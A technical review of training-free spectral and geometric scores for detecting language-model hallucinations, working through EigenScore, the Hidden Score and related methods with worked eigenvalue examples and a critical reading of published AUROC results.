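# Training-free spectral and geometric scores for detecting language model hallucinations

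## Hidden states, attention maps and how hallucination detectors are judged

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or something that the source text in its prompt does not support. Most hallucination detectors give each answer a score that should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some compute the score from the answer's wording or the probabilities of its words. Others use the vectors and tables of weights that the model computes internally. Training-free spectral and geometric scores use linear algebra (eigenvalues, determinants, the volume that a set of vectors spans) to reduce those vectors and weights to a single number. In the pure case, the formula is fixed and needs no answers labeled true or false beforehand.

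The word hallucination covers several failures, and studies differ in which they test. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) separates faithfulness hallucinations, where the output contradicts its source, from factuality hallucinations, where it contradicts facts about the world. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower class called confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could change the answer. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, however, it repeats the same error on every run, and a detector that measures disagreement among answers will miss the error.

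### From tokens to hidden states

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model replaces each token with a vector of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, write the step, leaving out some normalisation, as

$$H_{l+1} = H_l + A_{l+1} + M_{l+1}$$

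where $H_l$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, $A$ is the contribution of attention and $M$ that of a small feedforward network. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, two open models from Meta that recur in this literature, both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a text of 100 tokens leaves 3,200 such vectors to choose from. At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and carries on.

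The feedforward network treats every token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the value vectors with those weights. The table of weights, one row per token, is the head's attention map. An invented map for three tokens might be

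$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second token takes 60% of its update from the first token and 40% from itself. Attention is causal, meaning that a token cannot draw on later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The matrix is therefore lower-triangular, and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, here 1, 0.4 and 0.2, which are each token's attention weight on itself. The determinant is their product, 0.08. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) also treats the map as a weighted graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights on the edges.

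A detector can collect hidden states and attention maps while the model writes, or afterwards by feeding the finished text back through the model, which is called teacher forcing. With the same model, both methods give the same states, apart from rounding, because no token's state depends on later tokens. Teacher forcing also works with a substitute model. Sriramanan and colleagues pass answers from GPT-4, whose internal states are not public, through Llama 2-7B and score Llama's states. The score then describes the substitute's states, which may not resemble those of the model that wrote the answer.

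### Gram matrices and log-determinants

Take two hidden states, scale each to length 1, and suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. Their Gram matrix, the table of all inner products, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det G = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, so the area is about 0.44. With a cosine of 0.1, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the determinant is 0.99 and the area is almost 1. The determinant is small when the vectors point in similar directions and grows as they spread out. With more than two vectors, the determinant is a squared volume.

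Eigenvalues split this volume up by direction. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. When the cosine is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 for what the two vectors share and 0.1 for what sets them apart, and their product is 0.19. When the cosine is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9. The log-determinant is the sum of the eigenvalues' natural logarithms, which is −1.66 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. Summing logarithms avoids multiplying hundreds of eigenvalues, whose product can be too small or too large for a computer to store.

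The logarithm makes the log-determinant very sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues. If the two vectors are identical, one eigenvalue is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Two identical unit vectors then have a log-determinant of −6.21, which depends mostly on the added constant. The log-determinant also depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling one of the vectors multiplies the determinant by four and adds 1.39 to its logarithm, although no direction has changed.

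A covariance matrix is a Gram matrix of centred vectors, usually divided by the number of observations, but the literature uses the term loosely. Chen and colleagues centre each answer's vector by subtracting the mean of its own coordinates, which does not remove what all the answers have in common. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, do remove it, by subtracting the average vector over all answers before they look for the main directions of variation. Sriramanan and colleagues subtract nothing and still call the result a covariance.

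### Three families of detector

Training-free scores on internal states apply a fixed formula to hidden states or attention maps. EigenScore, from *INSIDE*, measures the spread of hidden states across several sampled answers, while the Hidden Score, from *LLM-Check*, measures the volume spanned by the hidden states of the tokens in a single text. Both scores need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on a closed model unless another model substitutes for it.

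Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states with true/false labels. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) presents the standard example, SAPLMA, a feedforward network with three hidden layers. It is trained on the hidden states a language model produces when processing labelled statements about cities, chemical elements and four other topics. On topics held out of training, its average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2-7B.

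Output-based methods use only the text of answers and sometimes the token probabilities. Four of them are the usual baselines.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Some papers leave out the exponential, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of the answers.

Length-normalised entropy computes the same average negative log-probability for each of several sampled answers, then averages the results. Dividing by length keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they have more tokens.

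To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and group those that entail each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same group. The score is the entropy over the groups. If each group is weighted by the number of answers in it, ten answers with one meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) does not need the model's probabilities. It draws 20 further answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. Manakul et al. tested five ways of checking, including a separate inference model that estimates how strongly each sample contradicts the sentence.

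Training-free internal scores are appealing because they need no labeled training data. Labeling takes human work, and Du and colleagues point out that it has to continue as new models produce new kinds of output. Annotators also disagree about the labels. Manakul and colleagues had 1,908 sentences labeled by hand, and on the 201 that two annotators both labeled, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for three grades of accuracy and 0.75 for two.

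Sampling methods need no labels, but they multiply the computation for every query. In timings by Sriramanan and colleagues on one graphics processor, SelfCheckGPT took about 76 seconds per example and EigenScore about 98, against 2.7 seconds for the Hidden Score over all 32 layers. Perplexity also needs no labels and takes as little computation as any internal score, so there is little reason to use an internal score that cannot outperform it.

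Probes are quick once trained, but they may not transfer. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced SAPLMA with nearly the original results. With OPT-6.7B, layer 20 was the best layer on the template-made statements, at 71% accuracy. On sentences that OPT itself had written, accuracy at the same layer was 60%, and the last layers were best, at 64%. Moving the decision threshold to about 0.89 raised the last layer's accuracy to 73%, but finding that threshold took labelled sentences of the new kind. Some of the signal therefore carried over, but the best layer and the threshold did not. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a logistic regression on the final hidden state, which performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

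### AUROC

Nearly all of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the fraction of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer in which the hallucinated answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to be higher for correct answers. Reversing its sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

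AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks passages, so it requires no threshold and is unaffected by how common hallucinations are. This makes it convenient for research, but it also makes detectors look a little better than they are in practice, where someone must choose a threshold and accept the false alarms. One attention-based score in *LLM-Check* had an AUROC of 0.72, yet at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the sound passages, it caught only 15% of the hallucinated ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Manakul and colleagues report, does depend on how common hallucinations are. In their data, 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, so guessing already scores 0.73.

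An AUROC also depends on how the answers were labelled correct or incorrect, so the same detector run on the same answers can get different AUROCs. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge correctness. Manakul and colleagues used human judgments.

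### No labels, no training, one pass

Papers describe detectors as unsupervised, training-free or efficient, which are separate properties. A method needs no labels if nobody has to mark answers true or false at any stage, including when researchers choose its settings. It needs no training if it fits no parameters, whether to true labels or to guessed ones. It is single-pass if it needs only one run of the model over one answer. Chatterjee and colleagues define single-pass more strictly, as requiring no model run beyond the one that generated the answer. By that definition, teacher forcing a finished answer counts as an extra run, though it takes far less compute than generating ten more answers.

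| Method | Correctness labels | Fitted parameters | Answers needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | None in the formula | None | Several (10 in *INSIDE*) |
| Hidden Score | None in the formula | None | 1 |
| LapEigvals | Yes, for training | Logistic regression | 1 |
| HaloScope | For settings only (100 validation questions) | Classifier trained on guessed labels | 1 |
| SAPLMA | Yes, for training | Feedforward network | 1 |
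| Perplexity | None | None | 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | None | None | Several |
| Semantic entropy | None | None, but borrows a trained entailment model | 10 |
| SelfCheckGPT | None | None, but most variants borrow a trained model | 1, plus 20 samples |

EigenScore is training-free and label-free but not single-pass. LapEigvals, the method of Binkowski and colleagues, uses eigenvalues from the attention maps of one run as inputs to a supervised classifier, so it is spectral but belongs with the probes. HaloScope looks for a hallucination direction in unlabelled answers, uses that direction to guess which answers are false, and trains a classifier on the guesses. It still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues use a labelled validation set to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off. Of the five internal-state methods in the table, only the Hidden Score is training-free,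 label-free and single-pass, and it still requires someone to choose which layer to read.

Whether a method needs labels can also depend on the implementation. Li and colleagues list the detector MIND as unsupervised, which fits its original design, but their version trains its classifier on labelled answers because the original way of making training data did not suit their range of tasks. Their version of HaloScope also uses the training labels, to choose the number of directions and the sign of the score. The benchmark results for both methods therefore come from versions that used labels.

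## Log-determinant of the covariance across sampled answers

EigenScore measures how widely a model's answers to one question scatter in the space of its hidden states. Chen and colleagues reasoned that if a model has learned the answer, ten sampled answers will mean much the same thing and their hidden states will lie close together, but if it hasn't, the answers will differ in meaning and the states will spread out. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT rest on the same idea. EigenScore is therefore a sampling method that reads internal states, and its running time is essentially the time needed to sample the answers. The experiments in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) took four to eight hours on one consumer graphics card, and most of that time went into generating the repeated answers needed for EigenScore and a text-based consistency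 check.

### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question. Chen and colleagues use K = 10.
2. From each answer, keep one vector, the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, then take the inner product of every pair of vectors. This gives a K by K matrix.
4. Add 0.001 to each entry on the diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.001.
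5. Average the logarithms of the K eigenvalues.

In symbols, let $Z$ hold the K vectors as columns, each with $d$ coordinates. Then

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad J_d = I_d - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

where $J_d$ does the subtraction in step 3 and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + 0.001\,I$. With ten answers the matrix is only 10 by 10, however long the hidden states are. A higher score means more scatter, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of hallucination. They justify the formula as the entropy of a Gaussian distribution.

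The subtraction in step 3 keeps what the answers have in common. Suppose two answers both have the hidden state (3, 1, 2). The mean of the coordinates is 2, so both vectors become (1, −1, 0). Every inner product is then 2, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0 before the 0.001 is added. An ordinary covariance would instead subtract the average of the two answers, leaving two zero vectors and no positive eigenvalue. In EigenScore's matrix, the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects what the answers share, and the smaller ones reflect how they differ.

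The shared part has little influence on the score because the logarithm compresses it. In the cases Chen and colleagues print, the largest eigenvalue ranges from about 2 to 5.3, so its logarithm, divided by ten, adds only 0.03 to 0.07 to the score.

Other implementations change some of these steps. Chen and colleagues use the hidden state of the answer's last token, taken from the middle layer. In their benchmark OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens and by default take them from the last layer. Two studies that both report an EigenScore may therefore have computed it from different vectors.

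### What the floor does

Chen and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's sampled answers to more than a dozen questions, along with the eigenvalues, so anyone can recompute the scores. The results match the printed scores only if the logarithms are base 10.

Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" ten times. The eigenvalues are 5.235 and nine copies of 0.001. The logarithm of 5.235 is 0.72 and that of 0.001 is −3, so the score is

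$$\frac{0.72 + 9 \times (-3)}{10} \approx -2.63$$

When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave varied answers, including "in the liver", "small intestine", "fat" and "fatty tissues". The ten eigenvalues are 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042, 0.025 and three copies of 0.001. The base-10 logarithms of the first seven add up to −4.95 and those of the other three add up to −9, so the score, which is the average of all ten, is about −1.40.

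An eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001 contributes −3/K to the score, or −0.3 when K is 10. In the Stanley Cup case, the eigenvalues at the floor contribute −2.7 and the largest eigenvalue adds 0.07, for a score of −2.63. In the iron case, the eigenvalues at the floor contribute −0.9 of the −1.40. Most of the difference between the two scores therefore comes from how many eigenvalues are at the floor.

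That number depends on how many answers repeat each other word for word. Randomness in sampling affects only which tokens are chosen, so two answers with the same tokens have identical hidden states, and the second adds no new direction to the volume. The ten answers about iron contain seven distinct wordings, and seven eigenvalues lie above the floor. The two counts agree in nearly all the printed cases. EigenScore is thus largely a count of distinct wordings, adjusted by the distances between them.

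| Question | Model's main answer | Distinct wordings in 10 | EigenScore | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the Holy Roman Emperor? | electors | 1 | −2.63 | Correct |
| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | the detroit red wings | 1 | −2.63 | Wrong |
| From whom did the United States win independence? | britain | 3 | −2.23 | Correct |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Joseph Nye Welch | 5 | −1.85 | Correct |
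| Which body part takes up most of the primary motor cortex? | the hand | 5 | −1.69 | Wrong |
| When did mass in Latin stop? | 1969 | 6 | −1.59 | Wrong |
| Where is iron best absorbed? | in the small intestine | 7 | −1.40 | Wrong |
| Where does the Highway of Heroes start and end? | Ottawa and Toronto | 9 | −1.05 | Wrong |

Chen and colleagues flag an answer as a hallucination when its score is above −1.74, a threshold they chose with the help of the labels. By that rule EigenScore is right on every row except the Stanley Cups. (The iron label is harsh. The reference answer is the duodenum, which is the first part of the small intestine.)

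The distances between hidden states also affect the score. Four of the printed questions have six distinct answer wordings each, yet their scores range from −1.62 to −1.41. When the model names Britain, England and Great Britain as the country from which the United States won its independence, the hidden states are close together and the score stays low, although perplexity, length-normalised entropy and SelfCheckGPT all flag the answer at their own thresholds. But small differences in form also affect the score. One list of answers contains both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", and its smallest eigenvalue above the floor is 0.005. That eigenvalue probably comes from the full stop, which would then raise the score by 0.07.

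Two rows of the table show that EigenScore can be higher for answers that differ mainly in wording than for answers that differ in meaning. On the end of the Latin mass, nine of the ten answers give the year 1969, in forms such as "in 1969", "around 1969" and a full sentence about the Roman Missal. On the "sense of decency" question, five answers name Joseph Welch, four name Joseph McCarthy and one names Stalin. Grouping the answers by the year or person they name, as semantic entropy would ideally do, gives an entropy of 0.33 for the mass and 0.94 for the quotation. EigenScore reverses that order, with −1.59 for the mass and −1.85 for the quotation. Its ranking agrees with the labels here, but because of varied phrasing rather than disagreement about the answer.

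### Errors that a model repeats

The first two rows of the table have the same score. One answer is right and the other is wrong (the Montreal Canadiens have won the most Stanley Cups), and nothing in the matrix separates them. Whenever all ten answers are identical, nine eigenvalues sit at the floor and the score depends only on the largest, which is ten times the squared length of the one centred hidden state, plus 0.001. Ten copies of "Edward Kenway", in reply to a question about who the player is in the game *Assassin's Creed 4*, score −2.67 instead of −2.63 because that vector is shorter. The length of a vector is a poor guide to truth. (The dataset counts this answer as wrong because its reference is "third-person perspective", although Kenway is the game's main character.)

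Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and try to reduce such unanimity by clipping extreme activations while the model generates. Without an intervention like this, changing the threshold cannot help, because any threshold low enough to flag the Red Wings answer would also reject the electors answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how often models repeat their errors. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly as the models grew, while the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply. If that trend holds, sampling will be unable to expose a growing share of models' errors.

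Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on each kind of error, using four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Values below 0.5 make sense because every self-consistent error comes from a unanimous sample, while some correct answers do not. They did not test EigenScore. Its results would differ somewhat on errors that keep one meaning but vary in wording, because it is sensitive to wording, although correct answers vary in wording too.

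The hidden states hold some information about repeated errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a supervised probe on the last token's hidden state, trained on labelled answers from the same question set, reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. EigenScore cannot use that information because it only compares a model's answers with each other, so ten identical vectors get the same score wherever they lie in the space.

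### The original results

Chen and colleagues published their results in early 2024. They tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which were already small models for the time, on four question sets. CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928) include a passage that contains the answer, while the model must answer the questions in Natural Questions (3,610) and TriviaQA (9,960) from memory.

They labelled answers automatically in two ways. The first method counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference, which measures the longest sequence of words the two share, is above 0.5. The second counts it as correct if a separate sentence encoder gives the answer and the reference a cosine similarity above 0.9. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA-7B with the cosine-similarity labels.

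| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

The most informative comparison is with lexical similarity, the average ROUGE-L overlap between pairs of sampled answers. It also uses ten answers, but only their text, so it should do as well as EigenScore if EigenScore only measures differences in wording. EigenScore leads by 0.056 on CoQA and 0.066 on SQuAD, so the hidden states seem to add something when the model answers from a passage. The lead shrinks to 0.027 on Natural Questions and disappears on TriviaQA.

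Part of this lead comes from feature clipping, which the main comparison applies only to EigenScore. Clipping raises EigenScore's results by 0.006 to 0.012 in the four settings where Chen and colleagues measured it. Without clipping, EigenScore still reaches 0.793 on CoQA with LLaMA-7B, so it keeps most of its lead there.

EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity also depends on the labels. With ROUGE-L labels, the lead falls to 0.030 on CoQA, and lexical similarity is ahead on TriviaQA, at 0.840 against 0.829. Stricter labels favour EigenScore, whose lead on CoQA grows from 0.006 at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 to 0.042 at 0.7.

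Perplexity needs only one answer, and on TriviaQA it beat EigenScore with all three models under the similarity labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's short answers, mostly one or two words, for which averaging token probabilities loses little information. With OPT on Natural Questions, EigenScore required ten answers and an eigenvalue calculation, but its AUROC was only 0.002 higher than perplexity's under ROUGE-L labels and 0.015 higher under similarity labels. EigenScore improved on perplexity mainly on the two datasets with passages, where perplexity did badly.

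Further tests on LLaMA 2-7B and Falcon-7B gave similar results. On CoQA with similarity labels, EigenScore scored 0.786 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.724 with LLaMA 2-7B, and 0.808 to 0.767 with Falcon-7B. Chen and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and reported accuracy at the best threshold. With 50 example prompts, EigenScore classified 81.3% of answers correctly and SelfCheckGPT 78.3%. A method that trains 1,024 small classifiers on TruthfulQA reached 83.3%, though that is its best result on the validation set.

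### Against semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT

Chen and colleagues leave semantic entropy out of their main comparison but include it in a separate one on CoQA, with the same three models. Under ROUGE-L labels, scores ranged from 0.757 to 0.798 for EigenScore, 0.729 to 0.770 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.667 to 0.717 for semantic entropy.

Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figures from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves. They matched that paper's number of samples, ten for OPT and five for the LLaMA models, but other settings may have differed, which makes the apparently large margin over semantic entropy less certain. EigenScore with OPT and ten answers has the same ROUGE-L result, 0.775, in this comparison and the main one, but under similarity labels it scores 0.719 here and 0.765 in the main comparison, which suggests that the similarity labels changed. For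 SelfCheckGPT, they ran the variant that compares sentences by embedding similarity, not the ones that use an inference model or a prompt.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, ran both methods themselves with ten answers per question and found almost no difference. Averaged over four question sets, EigenScore and semantic entropy scored 0.762 and 0.759 with Llama 2-7B, 0.752 and 0.750 with Llama 2-13B, and 0.771 and 0.774 with Mistral-7B. The advantage over semantic entropy that Chen and colleagues reported therefore probably comes more from the borrowed figures than from the eigenvalues. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, found that EigenScore did much worse than SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant on two of three question sets with newer models.

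### Number of answers and temperature

Chen and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers, K, from 5 to 40 with LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions. Performance rose until about 15 answers and then levelled off. They recommend 20 as the best balance of accuracy and computation, although their main experiments use 10. Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 answers raised EigenScore's average from 0.762 to 0.781 with Llama 2-7B, but only from 0.752 to 0.753 with Llama 2-13B.

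Changing K also shifts the scale of the score. The ten identical answers about the Red Wings score −2.63. With five identical answers the score would be about −2.32, and with twenty about −2.80, because the share of eigenvalues at the floor is (K − 1)/K. This shift doesn't affect AUROC as long as every question gets the same number of answers, but anyone who changes K has to choose a new threshold.

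The higher the sampling temperature, the more often the model picks unlikely tokens. Counting distinct wordings is uninformative at either extreme, because almost every question yields ten identical answers near zero and almost none does at high temperatures. Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.5, from the five most likely tokens at each step. They found that performance dropped markedly above 1 and recommended a temperature between 0.1 and 1.

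The lower end of that range looks too low. With Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues found that EigenScore averaged 0.768 at temperature 0.5 and 0.771 at temperature 1. At temperatures 0.1 and 2, the best established method was asking the model whether its answer is false, which scored 0.703 and 0.664 respectively, so EigenScore must have scored lower at both. A bad choice of sampling temperature therefore lowers EigenScore's performance by more than the differences between it and its rivals.

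### Other measures of the same spread

Several later methods also measure spread across answers but use a different formula. Wang and colleagues use the effective rank. They take the singular values of a matrix whose columns are the answers' hidden states (for EigenScore's matrix, these would be the square roots of the eigenvalues before 0.001 is added) and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those numbers. It is 1 for ten identical answers and 10 for ten answers whose vectors are perpendicular and equal in length.

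For the iron question, this formula gives about 5.0 from the printed eigenvalues, compared with seven distinct wordings. Near-duplicates count for less than a full answer, and the result does not depend on an arbitrary floor. However, the formula improved on EigenScore by only 0.002 to 0.006 on average for the three models. The exact formula seems to matter little once the ten answers have been sampled.

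Access to the model's hidden states may also matter little. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computes a log-determinant from the embeddings of a separate sentence encoder, so it can be used on closed models. The paper sampled 20 answers per question from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the method on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, half of them answered wrongly. The method's AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. The paper did not test it directly against EigenScore. Its eigenvalue floor is 10⁻¹⁰ instead of EigenScore's 0.001, and it does not divide by the number of answers, K. In base-10 logarithms, an eigenvalue at the floor therefore contributes −10 to the score, compared with −3/K in EigenScore.

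Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, added the model's confidence to the determinant, for models that also take images, audio or video. Their score is

$$V = \frac{1}{2K}\log\det(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1 - p_i)$$

where $\Phi$ holds the K answers' embeddings, scaled to length 1, $\epsilon$ is a small floor, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to answer $i$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms and can be chosen without labels. The second term estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ. It can separate two questions that each produced ten identical answers, provided that the model found one of those answers less likely than the other. It can't help with an error the model repeats at high probability, and both Lau and colleagues and the developers of Semantic Volume explicitly leave such errors out of scope.

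### Efficient EigenScore

Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) wanted to track EigenScore throughout a model's training, which means recomputing it at successive checkpoints. In *Hallucination Detox*, they developed Efficient EigenScore, an approximation that avoids calculating eigenvalues.

It starts from the fact that the sum of the logarithms of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix's logarithm. The logarithm is hard to compute for a matrix, but a polynomial is easy. The method therefore replaces the logarithm with a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The first three are $1$, $x$ and $2x^2 - 1$, and each later one follows from the previous two:

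$$T_{m+1}(x) = 2x\,T_m(x) - T_{m-1}(x)$$

The method estimates the trace of each polynomial by drawing random vectors $z$ and averaging $z^\top T_m(C)\,z$, where $C$ is the matrix of inner products between answers. The recurrence reduces this to matrix-vector products, so the program never has to build $C$.

The eigenvalues must lie between 0 and 1 for this to work, so Mohammadzadeh and colleagues first rescale the data. In each coordinate, they subtract the mean over the answers and divide by the standard deviation. Then they divide everything by the largest singular value. This rescaling changes what the score measures. If all the answers are identical, every standard deviation is 0 and the division is undefined, whereas EigenScore gives its lowest values in this case.

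Rescaling also removes the size of the disagreement. With two answers that differ in every coordinate, each coordinate becomes +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, whether the original vectors were almost the same or far apart. The scaled eigenvalues are then always 1 and 0, so the score is always the same. With ten answers, rescaling preserves some information about the pattern of differences but not their overall size. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say that the result, which ranges from −1 to 1, can be seen as a metric in its own right.

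On a matrix with 100 million entries, the approximation took about 4 seconds and the exact calculation about 7. During training of Pythia 1B, a small open model, on Wikipedia text, computing the approximate scores took 4 minutes, compared with 8 for the exact ones, and the two training curves had nearly the same shape. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues did not test how well the approximation separates correct answers from wrong ones, so there is no AUROC to compare with EigenScore's.

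The saving does little to speed up detection at the time of answering. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues assume that the computation for EigenScore grows with the cube of the hidden state's length. That would be true of a matrix with a row for every coordinate, but the matrix in Chen and colleagues' formula has only one row per answer. In Chen and colleagues' timings, clipping and scoring together took 0.06 seconds per question, which is negligible compared with the time the model needed to write ten answers.

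## Volume and rank of token hidden states in a single pass

EigenScore uses a log-determinant to measure how far apart several answers to one question lie. The Hidden Score, from *LLM-Check*, applies the same log-determinant to the hidden states of the tokens in a single text, so it measures how widely those states spread and needs no further answers. The states differ even when the model is certain of every word, because the tokens are different words in different positions. Sriramanan and colleagues treat a larger spread as a sign of hallucination.

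The Hidden Score does not depend on repeated sampling, so it could in principle detect an error that the model makes every time, which EigenScore cannot do.

### Computing the Hidden Score

Sriramanan and colleagues join the prompt, including any system prompt, to the answer and run the model once over the whole text by teacher forcing. At one layer they stack the hidden states of all $m$ tokens as the columns of a matrix $H$. The score is the log-determinant of the Gram matrix divided by the number of tokens:

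$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$, which are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. Centring the matrix as EigenScore does made no noticeable difference. The printed formula has no floor, so the score would be minus infinity if two tokens had identical states or if the text had more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates (4,096 in Llama 2-7B).

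Because the matrix includes the prompt, part of the score has nothing to do with the answer. A Gram determinant can be built up one vector at a time. Each new vector multiplies it by the squared distance between that vector and the space that the earlier vectors span. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\det(H^\top H) = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log r_j^2$$

where $r_j$ is the distance from token $j$'s hidden state to the span of the states before it. No token's state depends on later tokens, so the prompt's terms are the same whatever answer follows. If a 900-token prompt precedes a 100-token answer, nine-tenths of the terms in the average come from the prompt.

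The Hidden Score also depends on both the directions and the lengths of the hidden states. For two vectors of length 1, lowering the cosine from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the log-determinant from −1.66 to −0.01, which raises the score by 0.83 after dividing by the two tokens. Doubling the length of every hidden state leaves the angles unchanged but doubles every singular value, which adds 2 ln 2, or 1.39, to the score. A text with longer hidden states can therefore score higher than one whose states point in much more varied directions.

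### Results on FAVA

The main test of *LLM-Check* uses FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written passages in which people marked errors by type. Sriramanan and colleagues counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any marked error, and sampled 167 passages with errors and 167 without. The Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.584 when Llama 2-7B processed the passages, 0.582 with Vicuna-7B, and 0.571 with Llama 3-8B.

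These results are only slightly better than guessing. With 167 passages in each class, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.03. Each figure also comes from the best layer, which was chosen after the results were known, although Sriramanan and colleagues found that the Hidden Score varies little between layers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the sound passages, the score with Llama 2-7B detected 12% of the hallucinated ones.

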